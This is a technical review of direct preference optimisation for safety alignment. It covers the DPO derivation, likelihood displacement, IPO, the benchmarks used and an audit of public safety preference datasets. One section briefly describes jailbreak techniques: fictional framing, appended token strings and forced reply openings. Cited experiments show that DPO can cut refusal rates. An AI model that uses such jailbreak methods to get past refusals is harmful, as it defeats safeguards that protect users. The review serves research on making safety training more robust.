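# Direct preference optimisation for safety, and how far its gains carry over to unfamiliar inputs

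## Background: safety training from preferences, and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In safety work, the better response is a safe one, often a refusal, and the worse one gives harmful help. A model in use will also receive requests unlike any in its training pairs. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, describe the safety DPO produces as brittle on such requests.

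Most experiments on this subject use open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mainly because of cost. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, chose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters partly because a single machine with eight graphics processors can train them. Results at that size may not hold for larger models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They found that the same preference training lowered the small models' scores on general language tests without worked examples but raised the large models' scores, and they warned against extrapolating from small models alone.

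### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x, in the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

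π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Viewed as a probability distribution over responses, the model is called a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. If someone asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's front door, a policy might put 30% of its probability on refusals, 60% on instructions and the rest on evasions or nonsense. Training moves probability between these groups. A response that training has made rare can still appear when someone samples the model many times, or when an attacker finds a prompt that makes it more likely.

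Pretraining on internet text produces a model that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer well. Supervised fine-tuning narrows this gap by training the model to imitate good answers, raising the probability of each demonstrated answer token by token. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on their answers to some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). However, the data for supervised fine-tuning contain no examples of what to avoid, and writing a good answer takes more effort than choosing the better of two.

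### Reward models, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In a safety pair, the chosen response is labelled "safe" or "safer" and the rejected one "unsafe" or "less safe".

RLHF uses such pairs to train an explicit reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, r. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so that one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

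P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2.0 and a set of lock-picking instructions 0.5, the gap of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that a labeller prefers the refusal. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy; the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

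The policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model, then trains against this reward model. It generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the response. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, and it uses another network, the critic, to predict the score. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of labellers.

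The weakness of this substitution is that the reward model learned from responses collected earlier, while the policy keeps changing and may drift towards responses unlike any that labellers compared. To measure the effect, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of them. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores showed similar progress. After that they diverged, and the reward model used to train the policy gave higher average scores than the other. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to that reward model and would have meant little to a person reading the responses.

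To restrain the drift, developers subtract a penalty from each score:

penalised score = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With β at 0.1, a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.3 from its score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave three purposes for the penalty: it preserves variety in the responses, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style-writing tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic.

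PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). DPO needs two, the policy and the reference model, because it trains directly on the preference pairs with a loss that already contains the KL penalty.

### What safety training aims at, and how researchers score it

Whether preference training makes a model safe depends on what the labellers reward. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness during training, even when a user's request was potentially harmful, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, while still helping normally with everything else. These aims conflict because a refusal is harmless but usually unhelpful. Bai and colleagues found that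 a reward model trained to recognise only helpfulness or only harmlessness did much worse than chance at recognising the other, although reward models trained on a mixture learned both.

The attack success rate, the usual measure of the first aim, is the share of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, that draw a harmful response. Some papers, including that of Kumar and colleagues, call it the harmful response rate when the prompts are plain. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, measures failure on the second aim. Both measures are needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

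Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most studies use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each response as harmful or not. Kumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and checked its labels against human labels on 200 responses. It matched the human labels on 93% of them, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it labelled safe, which suggests that their published rates of harmful responses are slightly too low. Three other judges matched the human labels on 82% to 91% of the same responses. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers that use different judges is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their models.

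### Training sets and test sets

Three public collections supply most safety pairs. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations with models and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply for the helpfulness data. When collecting the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which is then treated as the worse of the two. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

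PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 labelled preferences, with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and labels for 19 categories of harm. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and small models from the Llama family wrote the responses. In BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same project, people judged the two qualities separately without AI assistance. A new model trained on either dataset is therefore trained largely on text that other models wrote.

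The test sets are mostly lists of prompts without model answers:

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | Bluntly worded harmful instructions, widely used for testing jailbreaks |
| HarmBench | Harmful behaviours, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons work, for comparing automated attacks on equal terms |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe requests sorted by topic, for measuring refusal |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful instructions in categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta |
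| Do-Not-Answer | Prompts that a responsible model should decline |
| SALAD-Bench | About 21,000 safety prompts in 66 categories |
| StrongREJECT | Forbidden questions, with a grader that scores how specific and usable an answer is |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, for measuring over-refusal |

These sets overlap to an unknown degree. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes SALAD-Bench as drawing partly on existing public benchmarks, so good results on SALAD-Bench and on one of its sources may partly reflect the same prompts.

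### Six ways in which a test prompt can differ from the training prompts

A test is in-domain when its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and out-of-domain when they differ in some stated way. Papers often call out-of-domain tests "out-of-distribution", a term that covers several different kinds of change. To see how these differ, suppose that one safety pair has the prompt "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?", with a refusal as the chosen response and a list of tools as the rejected one.

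The smallest change from the training data is a new prompt from the same source, such as "What is the quietest way into my neighbour's house while she is at work?" Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT this way, using prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. A model that does well on such a test has learned more than the individual prompts, but it may still depend on phrasing that recurs throughout the collection.

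Another benchmark may ask for much the same thing but word it differently, as in "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a locked house." Kumar and colleagues measured how distinct such collections are by training a simple classifier to tell their training prompts, a filtered mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, from a benchmark's prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, it scored 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. The same test on two halves of the training data gave 0.503. Benchmarks differ in topic as well as wording, and the score does not show how much each contributes.

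A prompt from a rare harm category differs in topic from most of the training prompts. "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" has the same victim and a similar intent, but falls under computer crime. In the same study, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together supplied 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. A benchmark's average score can therefore depend heavily on topics that are rare in the training data.

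Translating a request keeps its meaning but changes every word, as in "Comment crocheter la serrure de la porte d'entrée de mon voisin ?" ("How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?"). More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was English, yet Ouyang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. If instruction-following carries over to French but refusal of harmful requests does not, the model will help with requests in French that it would refuse in English.

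A disguised request hides its aim or interferes with the model's reply. For example, a user might hide the aim by asking, "Write a scene in which a burglar teaches his apprentice to open my neighbour's front door, naming every tool." If a model refuses the plain question but complies with the altered one, the alteration is a jailbreak. Other jailbreaks append a string of odd-looking tokens to the request or force the reply to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary rewording because the attacker keeps searching until something works. A model may do well on every benchmark of plain requests and still comply with a jailbreak.

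The model should refuse the training prompt but answer the harmless look-alike, "How do I pick a good lock for my neighbour's front door?", which shares most of its words. Refusing the look-alike would suggest that the model had learned to refuse prompts containing words such as "pick", "lock" and "neighbour", rather than prompts that show an intent to break in.

### How much carries over, and whether the source of the responses matters

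Each of these changes needs its own measurement of how much of the safety learned through DPO remains. The result may depend on where the training responses came from. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of responses collected before training starts, often from other models. On-policy methods such as PPO use responses sampled from the current policy as it changes.

Xiao and colleagues rate classic RLHF as strong on unfamiliar prompts and DPO as weak. They also list RLHF as online and DPO as offline, but the two methods differ in whether they use an explicit reward model as well, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. A cleaner experiment keeps the DPO loss and changes only the source of the responses.

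The idea that fresh responses help is older than DPO. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs with one that they kept retraining on outputs from the policy as it changed. For summaries of online forum posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh data 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a given style, the fixed data worked about as well. Neither task involved safety, and the fresh data was used to train a separate reward model, which DPO does not have.

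## How DPO trains a model without a reward model

DPO needs no separate reward model because the optimal policy in RLHF has an exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues solved that formula for the reward, which expresses it in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give a response. Fitting the policy to preference pairs therefore fits a reward function at the same time. Each step of the derivation rests on an assumption, and some of these fail in ordinary safety training.

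### Deriving the loss

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself generates. Stating the goal this way assumes that a single number can express how good a response is.

Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives an equivalent task, which is to minimise the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β. To find the minimum, define a new distribution that reweights the reference model's responses by their rewards:

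π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The normaliser, Z(x), is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This assumes the policy can match any distribution over responses, but a real network can only approximate most of them.

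Suppose the reference model refuses the lock-picking question 30% of the time, gives instructions 60% of the time and says something else 10% of the time, and that the rewards for these responses are 2.0, 0.5 and 0. With β at 1, the optimal policy refuses 67% of the time and gives instructions 30% of the time. With β at 0.5, refusals rise to 90% and instructions fall to 9%. The probability of instructions never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies their original probability by a positive number.

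Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The formula requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. It is hard to use in practice because nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of exactly 20 tokens.

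The Bradley–Terry model removes this obstacle, because it uses only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β × log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β × log [π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β × log [π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a score and that labellers' choices follow these scores. This rules out cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when real preferences break this assumption, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model is therefore a weakness of both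 methods.

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. Training then fits θ to the recorded choices, just as RLHF fits its reward model. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β × log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β × log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Each of the two terms in the margin is the implicit reward of a response. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function differs from one of this form only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so this form excludes no useful reward function.

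Treating the result as equivalent to RLHF also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss and that the pairs cover the responses the policy might give. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, but other models wrote most of the responses in public datasets. Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model that wrote the HH-RLHF data, so as a partial remedy they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference model.

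### The gradient and the role of β

The gradient shows how each pair changes the model's parameters:

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The two pushes have equal weight, and because they act on the same parameters, one can partly undo the other.

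DPO weights each pair by the factor σ(−margin). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A margin of −2 gives a weight of 0.88, and a margin of +2 gives 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so correctly ranked pairs keep a small effect throughout training.

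The value of β determines how far probabilities must move to produce a given margin. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. With β at 0.5, a factor of e⁴, or about 55, is enough. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the weight fades.

Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in a test where GPT-2-large, a small early language model, learned to write positive film reviews. At every distance from the reference model, DPO earned a higher reward than PPO. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward in this test, which made an exact comparison possible. Their other experiments, on summaries and dialogue, used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

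### One pair with three possible endings

Suppose that, for some harmful prompt, the reference model gives the safe response a log-probability of −40 and the unsafe response −30. These are natural logarithms, so the unsafe response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. With β at 0.1, training might end in any of three ways:

| | Safe response (log-probability) | Unsafe response (log-probability) | Implicit reward, safe | Implicit reward, unsafe | Margin | Loss |
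|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ending A | −38 | −48 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Ending B | −45 | −55 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Ending C | −40 | −35 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

Ending A is what a developer would hope for. The safe response is about seven times as likely as before, and the unsafe one is now extremely rare. Ending B has exactly the same loss, although the safe response is now about 148 times less likely than at the start. The unsafe response's probability fell far enough to produce the whole margin.

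In ending C the margin is positive, so a developer who tracks how often the implicit reward ranks pairs correctly would count this pair as a success. Yet the unsafe response is still about 148 times as likely as the safe one, because the margin measures change since the start of training and the reference model was strongly biased towards the unsafe response. For this pair, the margin must exceed 1.0 before the safe response becomes more likely. Every pair in a training run can therefore have a positive margin while the model's behaviour stays the same.

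### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss constrains only a difference between two listed responses. In the example, those two responses start with a combined probability of about one in ten trillion. Nearly all of the model's output consists of other responses, such as refusals in different words, partial answers and other harmful instructions, none of which appear in the loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the gap with three possible responses and preference data on only two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third. If the ratio must be 3 to 1, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% satisfy it, and so do 3%, 1% and 96%. If the third response is harmful, the first policy gives it a fifth of the time and the second nearly always. The solution is unique only when the data cover every response the reference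 model can produce, and two responses per prompt cover very few of them.

Standard DPO trains offline, which also limits what its built-in KL penalty can achieve. It compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the preference dataset, so it doesn't directly penalise drift on other responses. PPO computes its penalty on responses that the current policy has just generated, so drift towards a new kind of response is penalised immediately.

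Prompts outside the training data do not appear in the loss. The model's responses to them change only because the same parameters produce its responses to all prompts. These indirect effects can be useful. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts, then had them summarise news articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of the articles beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. On forum posts the rates had been about 61% and 57%. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the human-written summaries differed between the two sources, but DPO did not carry over worse than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence, and it concerned only summarising. It does not show whether the implicit reward also ranks unfamiliar safe and unsafe responses correctly, which has to be tested by experiment.

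### Likelihood displacement

Several groups noticed during 2023 and 2024 that the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this "likelihood displacement" and asked where the lost probability goes. The effect is harmless if it goes to other good refusals, but if it goes to responses with the opposite meaning, training does the reverse of what the developer intended.

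Researchers had previously attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed the first two by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to favour "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

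A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities. A DPO update shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings have nothing in common, the chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls and the chosen token gains probability. If they are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the update may raise some third token's score more than the chosen token's.

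In an invented example, each token has one number on a scale from denial to agreement. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and their starting probabilities are 10%, 85% and 5%. "No" has a higher number than "Never", so training for "No" over "Never" raises the model's hidden number. If the hidden number rises by 2, each token's score changes by twice the token's number, which is −4 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has dropped from 85% to 24%, while that of "Yes" has risen from 5% to 76%.

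For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. They called it the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces along the chosen response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A higher score means the responses are more similar. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the score needed an empirical test. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses rose after training on low-scoring pairs, but fell further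 as the score increased among higher-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure from earlier work, did not predict the falls.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They started with two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used prompts from SORRY-Bench. Before training, each model generated two responses to every prompt, and these pairs then stayed fixed. A judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, picked the winner.

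DPO on these pairs made both models less safe. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. These rates are for the training prompts, but Razin and colleagues report similar drops on the 15% of prompts they held out. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the drop. Some prompts that had drawn two refusals before training drew compliant answers afterwards.

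The composition of the data explains much of the drop in refusal rates. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair makes a refusal less likely, and can also make other refusals with similar hidden embeddings less likely. To check this, Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, much as they had with the full data.

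Three remedies were compared. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because longer rejected responses tend to raise the score. This raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. The second added a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen response, which also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. The third replaced the self-generated pairs with SORRY-Bench's own responses, which various other models had written and people had labelled. With these pairs, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not collapse.

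The result is a warning about a particular kind of dataset. It does not show that DPO on clearly contrasting safe and unsafe responses makes a model unsafe, and the last comparison suggests the opposite. It also complicates the idea that a model's own responses make better training data. A model that already refuses most harmful requests will mostly generate pairs of refusals, so developers who sample from it have to select pairs that contrast. The CHES filter does this but discards at least 85% of the pairs. In the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which suggests that keeping only mixed pairs might be a simpler way to get part of the same effect.

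### Falling rejected responses and the spread to unseen ones

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem by looking at the rejected response. They described three tendencies of DPO: the probability of rejected responses drops sharply, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability spreads to responses that are not in the data.

Yan and colleagues demonstrated the pattern using a small network, four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. Early in training, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen responses lost probability too, while the two unseen responses gained it. They built the example to exaggerate the effect, which is weaker in real language models, where training usually uses each pair only once or a few times.

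Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than the demonstration. They found that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's, by a factor equal to the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 200. However, an update changes the network's parameters, and a given change in parameters moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which cancels this factor. The loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, as the gradient formula above shows.

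The comparison with explicit reward models has the same problem. The reward model's gradients were balanced, but they were measured in terms of scores and DPO's in terms of probabilities. The methods do still differ, because a reward model can lower one score without raising another, whereas a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Any probability the listed responses lose therefore goes to other responses. Another reason rejected responses move further is that a log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. In the worked example, the safe response's log-probability could rise by at most 40, while the unsafe response's could fall indefinitely.

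Yan and colleagues also tested real models, Baichuan2 with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the smaller model's answers. DPO on pairs that the model had generated itself raised this share to 37.1%, while DPO on pairs from outside sources lowered it to 26.8%. The larger model's share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own pairs and to 46.6% with outside pairs, so outside pairs harmed only the smaller model. Yan and colleagues argued that a model's own rejected responses start with a higher probability and therefore take longer to collapse. These tests are weak evidence about refusals, because probability can return to the correct answer to a mathematics problem, whereas a harmful prompt has many harmful answers.

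To slow the collapse, they used separate values of β for chosen and rejected responses and lowered the one for rejected responses. On a poetry task, with β for chosen responses held at 0.1, lowering β for rejected responses stopped bringing consistent gains below about 0.08. If DPO does too little to make rejected responses less likely, it becomes similar to supervised fine-tuning.

Later work has kept the basic finding and identified more causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training also raised the probability of responses outside the pair that were similar in meaning to the chosen one, which is helpful when they are good refusals. But when the data contained many pairs, updates from one pair interfered with related responses in others, which could lower the probability of chosen responses. *Stable Preference Optimization*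 (2025) cites an earlier analysis that traced DPO's behaviour largely to the supervised model that training starts from.

By 2026, researchers had not agreed on a remedy for displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report the problem and looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that would resist it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods that train directly on pairs. It links the problem to pairs with similar responses, as Razin and colleagues do. The CHES filter would discard such pairs, but this paper proposes using them as indirect comparison signals.

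### How IPO bounds the margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, addresses a different weakness of DPO, which is that no margin is ever large enough. The DPO loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. The cause is that most datasets record one choice per pair, so the chosen response appears to win 100% of the time, even if only 80% of people would have picked it. The Bradley–Terry model can represent certainty only as an infinite gap between rewards. The best fit then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, and the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer has any effect.

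According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF tends to overfit less on the same labels because its reward model fits them imperfectly and its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended limit on overfitting. Developers can stop training early instead, but they then have to choose when to stop.

IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

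IPO loss = (log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] − 1 / (2τ))²

Here τ plays the role of β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives an equivalent version in which the margin itself has a target of one half. The loss is the same for a margin above the target as for one equally far below it, so updates reverse direction once a pair's margin exceeds the target.

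Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues analysed a case with two responses that start out equally likely, one of which always wins. DPO raises the winner's probability to 100% at any β. IPO stops at 62% when τ is 1 and at 99.3% when τ is 0.1, so τ works as intended. They confirmed the contrast by training on three and four abstract options but did not test a language model. In safety training, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one version of its method on IPO and notes that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term.

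A bounded margin can leave the unsafe response more likely than the safe one when the reference model strongly favours it. With τ at 0.1, the target for the difference between the two log-ratios is 5, which is the difference in ending C of the worked example. The IPO loss there is zero, so training on that pair stops with the unsafe response still about 148 times as likely as the safe one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that whenever the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than 1 / (2τ), the rejected response remains more likely even at a perfect IPO loss. A smaller τ raises the target and solves this for a given pair, but it also weakens the restraint on every other pair.

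IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either. Endings A and B have the same IPO loss, just as they have the same DPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already observed that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near its starting value, but not the probabilities themselves. When Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO instead of DPO, the probability of the chosen token again fell, and tokens with the opposite meaning again became more likely.

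## What safe and unsafe pairs teach

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, regardless of why the labeller chose it. In public datasets, the labeller may have judged the response safe, merely safer than the other one, or better overall, and researchers have used all three kinds of label for safety training.

### Safe, safer and preferred

Suppose a model gives two responses to the lock-picking question. Response A names two tools that open most front doors. Response B names the same tools and explains how to use them.

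Three labellers can judge this pair differently without any of them making a mistake. If a labeller picks the safer response, A, DPO teaches the model to give a burglar less detail. If a labeller picks the more helpful response, B, DPO teaches it to give more. A labeller who judges each response separately calls both unsafe, so a developer who wants clean safety pairs discards this one because it has no safe response to choose.

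If a refusal replaced B, both ways of judging safety would favour the refusal. A labeller who judges only helpfulness might still choose A.

### An audit of two public datasets

Kumar and colleagues checked how well the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF suit safety training. They had GPT-4o-mini label every response as safe or unsafe, under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. They kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. The 10,931 pairs that passed, 11.8% of the total, make up a new dataset called PiKacHHU.

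| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF (single-turn) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

Each percentage is a share of all pairs examined in that dataset. None directly measures how often an unsafe response was chosen over a safe one, but subtraction gives an estimate, assuming that the filter kept every pair that met its condition. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 17.8% of chosen responses were safe and 16.0% of pairs passed the filter, so about 1.8% of pairs had two safe responses. Since 2.1% of rejected responses were safe, about 0.3% of pairs combined an unsafe chosen response with a safe rejected one.

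Inverted safety labels are rare in PKU-SafeRLHF by Kumar and colleagues' own counts, although they call the dataset's labels "effectively inverted". In about 82% of the pairs, both responses are unsafe, like the two sets of burglary advice above. In the inverted pair they print as an example, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The chosen response suggests putting the plate in the boot of the car, while the rejected one offers no advice.

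The same subtraction for HH-RLHF gives about 85% of pairs with two safe responses and about 2% with inverted labels. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in this dataset means less helpful. That is true of the helpfulness comparisons, but in the harmlessness comparisons "rejected" means more harmful. If many of the prompts were ordinary questions, to which both replies are harmless, the 87.2% could arise without any labelling errors.

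The audit relies on a single judge. Its 93% agreement with human labels was measured on outputs from models in the study, so its accuracy on the datasets' own responses is unknown. If it again labels some harmful responses safe, some of the chosen responses in PiKacHHU are harmful. Kumar and colleagues also did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so their experiments don't measure the filter's effect.

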